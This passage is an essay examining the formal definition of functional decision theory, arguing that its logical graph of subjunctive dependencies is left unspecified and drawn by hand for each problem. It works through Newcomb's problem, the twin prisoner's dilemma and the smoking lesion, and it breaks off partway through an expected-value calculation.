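# The unspecified logical graph in the formal definition of functional decision theory

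## Newcomb's problem and three ways to evaluate an act

According to functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would lead to the best outcome. Her decision function is the mathematical rule that maps her beliefs and desires to her actions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Their formal definition relies on a graph that records what else would change if the function's output changed. They draw this graph by hand for each problem and give no rule for deriving it. Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that set CDT and EDT against each other, helps show why FDT needs the graph.

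The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and nobody will touch box B before she chooses.

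| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines box B with no back, so that a friend on the far side can see inside but cannot signal to the agent. Whatever the friend sees, the agent would get more by taking both boxes. But nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only box B leaves with $1,000,000.

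### Conditioning and intervening

EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome (dollars stand in for utility here) by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, then adds the products. The theories disagree about what "if she performs the act" means. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, whose 1999 book on CDT they build on, as saying that decision theories disagree "about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

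EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes she has learned that she one-boxes, and asks what else she should then believe. Since the predictor is 99% reliable, she should believe with probability 0.99 that box B is full, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000, an error that doesn't change the ranking.) If she instead supposes she has learned that she two-boxes, the probability that box B is full drops to 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends one-boxing. This calculation requires that the agent not already be certain of what she will do, because she cannot condition on an act to which she assigns probability zero.

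A causal decision theorist thinks that this calculation is wrong to count what an act is evidence for, because only what the act would cause should matter. Suppose that an agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But taking the $1 would not cause there to be such a stranger, so if she simply took it instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option, and CDT takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential.

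To make "bring about" precise, Yudkowsky and Soares use a causal graph. Such a graph has a node for each variable in the agent's model and an arrow from one node to another where the one directly influences the other. For Newcomb's problem the main arrows run as follows:

```
predisposition → prediction → box B → outcome → value
predisposition → act → outcome
```

The predisposition is the kind of chooser the agent already was when the predictor studied her. It influences both the prediction and her act. The prediction determines whether box B is full. The contents of box B and her act together determine the outcome, which has a value in dollars.

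The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the do operator, an operation on such graphs that sets a variable to a value and updates only the variables downstream of it. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the act to "one box" and follows the arrows out of that node. The only arrow leads to the outcome, which she recomputes from the new act and the unchanged contents of box B. She then recomputes the value, which depends on the outcome and has no arrows leading out of it. The predisposition, the prediction and the contents of box B are not downstream of the act, so she leaves their probabilities alone.

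If the agent instead conditioned on one-boxing, she would infer backwards, against the arrow, that she probably had a one-boxing predisposition. From there she would infer forwards, along the other branch, that the prediction was one-boxing and the box was full. The do operator blocks this inference by treating the act as set from outside, so that it gives no evidence about its usual causes.

If the CDT agent assigns probability *p* to box B being full, her expected value is *p* × $1,000,000 after the intervention "one box" and *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 after the intervention "two boxes". The second is exactly $1,000 more for any value of *p*, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent typically finds box B empty.

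Interventions were used to state CDT before the dispute about FDT began. Hitchcock (2016) traces this use to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. The verdict also does not depend on Pearl's notation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their argument requires the graph to show only that the act has no causal influence on the prediction. Any version of CDT that respects this independence will two-box.

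### Asking about the function instead of the act

FDT also uses interventions but changes what the agent intervenes on. She treats her deliberation as computing a fixed mathematical function on a given input, and for each option she asks, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?"

They introduce the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way. A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more either way, and defects, as does her twin. An FDT agent asks what the reasoning she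 shares with her twin should conclude. Since both will act on that conclusion, they will either both defect or both cooperate. She prefers the million, so she cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, but because the agent's cooperation would be evidence that her twin will too.

FDT recommends one-boxing even if Newcomb's predictor is not a literal twin of the agent. The predictor can instead have an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so that when the agent supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the contrast with CDT by distinguishing a type (a pattern that can occur many times) from a token (one particular occurrence). The CDT agent intervenes on the token, this act by this body, while the FDT agent intervenes on the type.

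Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal and rejects the theory, restates the change from CDT to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A CDT agent considers what would happen if she were to choose A or B. An FDT agent considers what would happen if A or B were the right choice *according to FDT*. This supposition covers far more than her own present act, since if FDT recommended two-boxing, every agent who ever followed FDT in that situation would two-box. The predictor enters the calculation because the supposition extends this far, but the account so far does not settle exactly how far it extends.

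### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that is supposed to settle this *subjunctive dependence*. Their example is two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too, because both results depend on the same arithmetic. When two physical systems compute the same function in this way, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

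Calculators on Earth have a common cause for their agreement, since their histories of design and manufacture meet somewhere. To show that agreement doesn't depend on such a cause, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators on different sides of the universe. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree on the sum, and it would be odd to explain the agreement by a shared event in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit themselves on what a function is, or whether it exists in any weighty sense. They talk of a function on which both calculators depend because it simplifies the exposition.

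Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something different if the display had been different.

Correlation alone does not make one thing depend subjunctively on another. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent who imagines a change in one colour should therefore leave the other as it is, but if she imagines a different value for the sum, she should change both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same distinction to a standard example used against EDT, in which a lesion disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself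 is harmless. A predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, so its prediction depends subjunctively on her decision. The cancer does not, because the lesion involves no such model or reasoning.

The dependence need not be perfect. If a cosmic ray strikes a circuit or a predictor works from a crude model, the two outputs match less reliably, but each is still evidence about the other, as with the 99% predictor. FDT requires an agent that imagines a different output to also imagine corresponding changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on that output. The examples illustrate the extremes (the same sum on two displays, the same paint on two cases), but they do not provide a test for an unfamiliar pair of systems.

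### An "if" that could not be true

A second difficulty is that FDT requires the agent to suppose impossible things. A calculator might have displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 if it had been faulty, but there is no possible world in which the sum is 3159. The same is true of the agent's decision function. If it yields "one box" on a given input, it does so of logical necessity, and there is no possible world in which it yields "two boxes" on that input. A CDT agent supposes that her body does something it will not in fact do, which is false but possible. An FDT agent compares several outputs of one function on one input. At most one of these can be its real output, so every other supposition she makes is impossible. A conditional whose "if" clause could not be true is a *counterpossible*, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals is the main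 drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

They consider one way around it. The agent might ask what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is a possible state of affairs, and then imitate whichever function did best. This gains nothing in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied the function the agent really has. If she merely imagines having another one, the prediction doesn't change, and the match between act and prediction is lost. To restore the match, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as though it behaved like the other one. That again requires her to work out what would follow if her real function behaved differently.

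### Forerunners

FDT grew out of two earlier proposals, only one of which used a graph. Dai (2009) made the proposal without a causal graph in a blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks what the consequences would be if an agent's source code S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S on that input would receive Y, and so would any program that calls a different but logically equivalent piece of code. Further consequences are harder to trace, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the agent with beliefs about them. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory because the agent rates what to do on each possible input by its expected value before taking any observation into account.

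Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory includes the output of a computation as a node in the causal graph. His 2010 paper argues for this node with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected every transistor in both and know that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but have not worked out which. In a purely physical causal graph, knowing each machine's full initial state should make the two displays independent for you, like two dice. You would then assign a probability of one half to 669186 appearing on each screen, but only one quarter to it appearing on both. Someone who trusted the machines would instead expect the displays to match. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. He insists that the node represents the reasoner's uncertainty about a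 calculation, not an abstract object that acts on the physical world. He represents the agent's own decision with the same kind of node.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary posted in reply to a question from Dai, already admits to "visible incompletenesses" in generating graphs for computations that depend on one another, correlate uncertainly, or reason about one another without an exact simulation. A fallible predictor is an example of the last case. For this case, the 2010 paper draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, because a change in the computation would change the prediction but not vice versa. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that graphs of this kind are the wrong tool for uncertainty about related mathematical propositions, but leaves freeing decision theory from them to later work.

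## The formal definition and the graph it takes as given

The formal definition of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published seven years after *Timeless Decision Theory* still uses a graph. They start, though, from a formula without one, which EDT, CDT and FDT share:

```
EU(a) = sum over j of  P(a ↪ o_j ; x) · U(o_j)          (1)
```

Here *a* is an act, *x* is everything the agent has observed, the *o_j* are the possible outcomes and U gives the utility of each. The hooked arrow stands for the disputed "if she performs the act". P(a ↪ o_j; x) is the probability of an outcome in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a* after observing *x*, and the formula doesn't specify how she should construct that scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares picture her as holding a model of the world and making an altered copy of it for each act. She uses the copies only to compare acts, without believing them.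 An EDT agent's model is a probability distribution, which she alters by conditioning on the act, but CDT and FDT agents need more than a distribution.

### The equation for CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares define CDT as follows (their equation (2) is the one for EDT):

```
CDT(P, G, x) := argmax over a in A of  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )          (3)
```

P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model, and G is a causal graph of those variables. A is the finite set of acts available to her. ACT is the variable for what her body does, OBS is the variable for what she observes, and V is the utility of the outcome. E stands for expected value, and "argmax" returns the act with the highest expected value. To follow the equation, the agent conditions on her observations, uses the do operator to set ACT to each act in turn, and compares the expected values of V.

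P contains correlations, and G specifies which of them hold because of the act. The do operator preserves those and removes the rest. The agent could not tell from P alone which ones to remove. For instance, a distribution over barometer readings and storms could be the same whether barometers caused storms or falling air pressure caused both.

### A variable for the agent's own output

The equation for FDT looks similar:

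```
FDT(P, G, x) := argmax over a in A of  E( V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a) )          (4)
```

P now has to include logical variables, which stand for mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a variable for 6288 + 1048, and they hope P gives most of the probability to 7336. G becomes a logical graph, with arrows for mathematical and computational dependence as well as causation. The agent now intervenes on the *output node* instead of ACT. The output node is the logical variable for what the FDT procedure returns when its inputs are P, G and *x*.

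The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of equation (4) with different meanings. It stands for the act that the procedure selects, unless it is underlined, in which case it is the name of a variable inside the agent's model. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the notation, if *x* is 3, then Z followed by an underlined *x* is the name "Z3". The agent can use the name while she is still working out which act to select, so she does not need to know what she will do before she decides.

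The variable's name includes a description of P and G, and the variable is itself part of P and G. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows how a model can describe itself without containing an endless series of nested copies. A program can reproduce its own text without storing all of it, using a technique known as quining. The program stores a template with a blank in it as a string. When it fills the blank with the quoted string, the result is the program's complete text. A model can likewise contain a short recipe for its own description, which is enough for the agent to pick out the right variable. The theorem does not determine which arrows should lead out of that variable.

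Observations also enter the two equations differently. Equation (3) conditions on the observation, OBS = *x*, while in equation (4) *x* appears only in the name of the output node. If a CDT agent sees *y* instead of *x*, she conditions on *y*, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a different node, FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲), and does not condition on *y*. The FDT agent's graph therefore needs an output node for each observation that matters to the problem, and arrows that determine which of these nodes controls her act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy (a mapping from observations to acts), but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

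EDT, CDT and FDT agree in most everyday choices. Suppose that, according to G, the act causes everything that correlates with it, except perhaps the output node. Then the agent calculates the same expected utility whether she conditions on the act, intervenes on the act or intervenes on the output node. The logical part of G makes a difference only when something other than the output node, such as a prediction, correlates with the act without being an effect of it.

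### From a "true" operator to a graph

Before they arrive at equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write down a definition that they would rather have. It uses an operator called *true*, which takes any logical sentence and updates P to represent the scenario where that sentence holds. With such an operator one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are famous conjectures about prime numbers). FDT would then need only this:

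```
FDT*(P, x) = argmax over a in A of  E( V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a) )
```

This definition has no G. The agent applies the operator to a sentence such as "FDT, given P and x, returns *one-box*", and the result is a full description of what would be different if that sentence were true. Producing that description requires counterpossible reasoning, which nobody has satisfactorily explained. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to define the operator, but write that, fortunately, "we don't have to."

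"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" argues that FDT doesn't need a definition of the *true* operator. CDT already requires P to come with information about causal structure, so FDT can require P to come with information about logical, mathematical and computational structure too. Given a graph of that structure, Pearl's *do* operator can replace *true*, because it works the same way whether an arrow represents a cause or a logical dependence.

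This move gives FDT a third input, G, in addition to the P and *x* that FDT* takes. Someone must now put into G in advance whatever the *true* operator would have had to work out about the consequences of a different output. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of conditioning on the logical sentence instead, but they also lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

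Suppose a mathematician thinks that the twin prime conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are probably either both true or both false, and her P includes that correlation. If her G has an arrow from the twin prime conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis, setting the twin prime conjecture to "false" makes the Riemann hypothesis less probable. If the arrow runs the other way, or if a third proposition has arrows to both, the same intervention does not change the probability of the Riemann hypothesis. All of these graphs are compatible with her credences, so she cannot choose between them from her credences alone.

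### What equation (4) leaves open

Equation (4) requires only that G include an output node for the agent's actual inputs. Whoever draws the graph must decide which other logical variables to include, since there are infinitely many mathematical functions and only some are relevant. For example, if a predictor works from a rough model of the agent, and so computes a function that is not quite hers, that function could have its own node, or the prediction could depend directly on the agent's output node, with some added noise. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper on FDT, hold that the agent's output and the approximation should still vary together, but they accept that FDT needs a theory of similarity between functions to say when this is so.

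The next decision is which arrows to draw and what function gives each node's value from the values of the nodes that point to it. In a causal graph, causes normally come before their effects, which rules out many arrows, but mathematical facts have no order in time that could rule out arrows between them. If two different programs provably return the same output, the arrow between them could run in either direction, or a third node could have arrows to both. This choice changes the result of intervening on one program's output. Pearl's procedure also needs a graph without loops, which is awkward when two agents each reason about the other.

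FDT lacks both a method for finding the right graph and an account of what makes a graph right. Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph to be right about what would happen to the other variables if a logical variable took a different value. For a causal graph, this standard means that if someone set one variable, the others would respond as the graph implies. But nobody can change the value of a logical variable, so it is unclear what the standard means for a logical graph. Soares and Levinstein describe G in weaker terms, as encoding the agent's "views on subjunctive dependence". If those views had no standard to meet, an agent who drew no arrow from her output node to the prediction in Newcomb's problem could take both boxes and still follow equation (4).

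Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge most of this. They concede that the lack of an account of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, and they say that equation (4) rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than equation (3). They do not know how to construct the graph, or even whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it satisfactorily. They call the problem of inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they put it first among the questions the theory raises in their conclusion.

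Soares and Levinstein also acknowledge that there is "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity", and that FDT needs one to succeed unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. (Counterlogicals are conditionals that suppose a logical falsehood.) They end the abstract of their 2017 conference paper by saying that a full specification of FDT will require such a theory. The abstract of the version that Levinstein and Soares (2020) published in *The Journal of Philosophy* under the same title omits that sentence but does not announce a theory.

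Soares and Levinstein justify going ahead in 2017 without specifying the graph on the ground that, in every problem they discuss, it is clear what depends on the agent's output. They say that any correct theory must make several instances of one function change together. This constraint is reasonable, and it is enough for a prisoner's dilemma between exact twins, but it does not settle all of their cases. In one, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. They call it "less clear" how to model this problem for FDT and say there are several options. They prefer to make being a psychopath depend on the output of the agent's algorithm, since psychopaths are people who would act in certain ways. But they note that psychopathy might instead partly control the agent's actions without being determined by her algorithm. The constraint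 does not help choose between these models, because being a psychopath is not obviously an instance of any function.

### The comparison with causal graphs

The main defence of equation (4) is that CDT also takes its graph as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares leave aside how to construct G for both theories. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that without an account of subjunctive dependence, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also worked, replied in the comments that CDT is the same kind of promissory note. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2010 that a causal decision theorist also starts from a description of the problem's structure and leaves open how anyone learns it.

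The difference is that people know a good deal about how to learn causal structure, for example by experiment. If researchers assign a drug at random, they cut the link between taking the drug and its usual causes, such as being ill, so any difference between the groups is due to the drug or to chance. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how such a trial could in principle supply what a CDT agent needs. An experimenter finds agents sufficiently like herself who face the same problem, assigns each of them an act at random, and records what they observe and how much utility they receive. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that a Newcomb-style predictor could not have foreseen it. In that trial, agents told to take one box and agents told to take both would find box B full about equally often,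 so the experimenter would draw no arrow from the act to the prediction.

Causal structure also affects the patterns in data collected without experiments. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer may be uncorrelated overall, but among mornings when the lawn is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on if it didn't rain. This pattern suggests that arrows run from both rain and sprinkler to the wet lawn, and not the other way. Such inferences rely on assumptions, for instance that independence in the data is not a coincidence, and sometimes cannot distinguish between graphs (with only two correlated variables, the arrow could run either way). Still, Pearl's methods give a causal decision theorist a way to discover that her graph is wrong.

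It is hard to see how either approach could work for logical variables. An experimenter can rewire a calculator to display a wrong answer for 6288 + 1048, but this does not change the sum or what any other working calculator displays. She can reprogram an agent, but then the agent runs a different function, and the old function's output on that input stays the same. Passive observation requires variation, but the sum is 7336 in every case that anyone could record, and a quantity that never varies does not correlate with anything. A reasoner's confidence about a sum she has not yet worked out can vary, but this is variation in her beliefs, not in arithmetic.

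A predictor's track record is not enough to specify the graph G. If 99 of a predictor's last 100 predictions were right, an agent has excellent evidence that the predictions correlate with behaviour. But the lesion that disposes people to smoke could correlate with their behaviour just as strongly. FDT needs G in order to treat the two correlations differently, so their strength cannot determine G.

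Demski recognises that a method for learning physical causes may seem much more plausible than one for learning logical dependence, but he doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. He suggests that the robot would surely find it easier to infer that it directly controls the copy than to work out that the two run on different computers and are causally independent. He has a point about what the robot would come to believe, since the copy matches every new move it tries. But the robot's trials are not experiments in Pearl's sense, because its choice of move comes from the program it shares with the copy. If an engineer overrode the robot's move from outside, the copy's move in that round would not change. Demski also says that causal methods, applied naively to logical uncertainty,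 would tend to produce logical structure only by "unprincipled accident", and that the result would not necessarily suit FDT.

Demski calls the difficulty of specifying logical counterfactuals so grave that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he thinks none can. If physics is ultimately mathematics, he argues, then asking what would happen if one acted differently also means asking what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. EDT has trouble too, with agents who can prove in advance what they will do. Demski does not expect ready agreement about CDT, and even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that CDT shares FDT's problem. Whether or not physics is mathematics, a causal decision theorist can still run a randomised trial, and a functional decision theorist has no comparable procedure.

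### Replies that do not rely on the analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT can do without a finished theory for now. They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either this claim or its negation is likely a contradiction. This shows that people can reason from premises that may turn out to be impossible. But a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false does not know whether it is, and she often hopes to derive a contradiction and so prove the conjecture. An FDT agent has to keep supposing that her function returns "two-box" after she has become almost certain that it returns "one-box". Proving that the supposition is contradictory doesn't help her, because she wants to know how much money she would have if it were true.

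People seem able to reason from some suppositions of this more demanding kind. *Distance Functions are Hard*, an online post, contrasts "if 0 = 1", which yields only incoherence, with "if the Modularity Theorem were false", which seems to describe a world we can reason about, even though mathematicians have proved the theorem. According to the post, we don't satisfactorily understand why the two differ, even in restricted mathematical settings. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't help us find a rule for drawing G.

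They add that an FDT agent does not need to evaluate counterpossibles in general, only to answer questions like how a predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. They say this may be easier, and that people already have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to think about what their actions imply for the prediction. But this restricts only the "if" clause. FDT requires the agent to change *all and only* the things that depend on her output, so she must also work out which things in her model stay the same. Human practice doesn't clearly favour FDT either. A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has usually noticed that someone predicted her choice, but she holds the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

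For the purposes of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares are not concerned with how an agent identifies subjunctive dependencies, so long as she imagines the right changes. This is a legitimate way to divide up the work, but it makes their results conditional on a graph that has the right arrows. They acknowledge the condition in their conclusion, where they say that FDT yields a step-by-step procedure *given* a theory of subjunctive dependencies. The condition is harder to reconcile with their opening claim that FDT needs no ad hoc adjustments for each new problem. The rule in equation (4) stays the same, but someone has to draw a new G for each problem, and the rule does not prevent her from drawing whichever graph delivers the act she already favours.

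As Demski understands it, the authors meant to leave this room. He writes below MacAskill's essay that FDT "was intended as an umbrella term" for decision theories in MIRI's style, meant to illustrate the critical points without too many commitments, and that its vagueness was "partly by design". MIRI's *New paper* (2017), the institute's announcement of Soares and Levinstein's paper, gave readers reason to expect something more definite, since it introduced FDT as the institute's "proposal for a general-purpose decision theory". If Demski is right, equation (4) is a template, and each rule for supplying G would turn it into a different theory. An argument that FDT does well in some problem would then support only those versions whose rule produces the arrows the argument relies on. Demski points to updateless decision theory as a more concrete theory, and he regards it as well defined for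 single-player games. He grants that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic, the cases where the missing parts of G matter most.

### A later definition with the same gap

MacDermott and colleagues give FDT a new formal definition, using what they call *mechanised* causal graphs. In these graphs each ordinary variable has an additional parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Their graph for Newcomb's problem looks roughly like this:

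```
decision rule → act → utility
decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → utility
```

The decision rule takes the place of the "predisposition" in the older causal graph. A CDT agent still intervenes on the act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the rule:

```
CDT:  E( U | do(D = d), Obs = obs )
FDT:  E( U | do(D̃ = d̃) )
```

U is utility, D is the act and D̃ is the decision rule. The FDT line does not condition on what the agent has observed, which makes the theory updateless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the agent chooses only her function's output on the current input. MacDermott and colleagues note this but, for simplicity, treat the FDT agent as choosing the whole rule.

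Under their definition, an ordinary causal graph can support one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without any logical arrows. If a predictor bases her prediction on the agent's decision rule, the rule causally affects the prediction, so a version of CDT that intervenes on the rule takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues call this version updateless CDT. An experimenter could obtain its graph by assigning decision rules to agents at random, just as she could assign acts at random for ordinary CDT.

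The prisoner's dilemma between twins is harder. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Suppose the agent and her twin are programs with the same source code. Intervening on the agent's decision rule might mean changing what the code compiles to on her machine alone. The twin's rule then stays the same, and the shared source code is a common cause of both rules. Or it might mean changing what the code compiles to everywhere, which changes the twin's rule too. FDT needs the second kind of intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues call a graph built on it a *logical-causal* model. They can easily imagine the result of such an intervention, but they cannot say how anyone could discover it from observation and experiment. FDT thus has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle,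 how its agents could find out what they need to know. Solving it, they write, would take "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

| Theory | What the agent does with her model | How someone could obtain the model | Act in the twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | Observe similar agents | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act | Assign acts at random | Defect |
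| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the decision rule in a physical graph | Assign decision rules at random | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | Observe similar agents and their rules | Cooperate |
| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule in a logical-causal graph | No known method | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to them to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, but they also use it to explain why a predictor depends on the agent's decision and a lesion does not. An agent using updateless EDT would not need the logical graph G, because she would not be trying to distinguish dependence from correlation.

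## The authors' hand-drawn decision graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their equations to three imaginary agents, Eve, who follows EDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. For most of the problems, they write down probabilities, draw a causal graph for Carl and a logical graph for Fiona, and work out what each agent does. Fiona uses equation (4) every time, so redoing her calculation with one arrow added or removed shows how much the verdict depends on that arrow.

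### Newcomb's problem

Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem has two paths from the output node to the money:

```
output node → act → value
output node → prediction → box B → value
```

The prediction matches the output with probability 0.99. Carl intervenes on his act, and no arrow leads from his act to the prediction. Fiona intervenes on the output node, and her verdict depends on the arrow between that node and the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this arrow because "her algorithm and the predictor's prediction subjunctively depend on the same function".

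When Fiona sets the output node to "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99 in the scenario she imagines, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. When she sets it to "two boxes", the probability falls to 0.01 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. (Eve gets the same figures by conditioning.)

If the graph has no arrow to the prediction but is otherwise unchanged, box B is full with the same probability in both scenarios. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is, so Fiona follows equation (4) exactly and takes both boxes, as Carl does.

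If the arrow stays in the graph, Fiona one-boxes even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r*. One-boxing is worth *r* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she one-boxes whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that Fiona should take both boxes, since she can work out that she will one-box and so can be 99% sure that box B is full. They answer that to imagine two-boxing, she has to imagine her function returning a different output, and box B is downstream of that output. In the imagined scenario the box is probably empty, however confident she is that it is really full. They compare this to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false.

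Whether Fiona accepts the classic argument for two-boxing also depends on the arrow. The argument is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. This holds the contents of the box fixed while the act varies, which is correct only if the arrow is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of constructing hypothetical scenarios has its own notion of one act "dominating" another, so dominance cannot be a neutral test of decision theories. That seems right, but it also means Fiona cannot use her own notion of dominance to defend the arrow, since that notion already includes the arrow.

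### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion disposes people to smoke and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The lesion corresponds to the predisposition, cancer to the prediction, survival to a full box, and smoking to two-boxing. Eve can therefore reuse her probabilities from Newcomb's problem, and she refrains from smoking. Carl can reuse his probabilities and his graph, and he smokes.

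Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona's graph "cannot be re-used in the smoking lesion problem". Reusing it would put an arrow from her output node to cancer. They leave that arrow out because the cancer "does not depend upon the output of the FDT procedure". In this simple version of the problem, Fiona has the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem. With the arrow, smoking would be worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, so she would refrain. Without it, her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes.

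The graph that Yudkowsky and Soares actually draw is more complicated, because the lesion changes what the agent wants. They give her two possible utility functions, one that values smoking at $1,000 and one that values it at −$1. Since her utility function is part of her model, there are two possible sets of inputs to FDT, and the graph needs an output node for each:

```
lesion → cancer → death → value
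lesion → act → value
output node (likes smoking) → act
output node (dislikes smoking) → act
```

If the agent has the lesion, the "likes smoking" node controls her act, and otherwise the other node does. Fiona cannot tell which node controls her act because she has no introspective access to her preferences, although her calculation uses them.

Take the case where Fiona likes smoking. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and *q* her probability that the other node's output is "smoke". With the lesion she has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, worth $10,000, and without it she has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Her two options come to:

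```
smoke:    p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
refrain:  p × $10,000            + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
```

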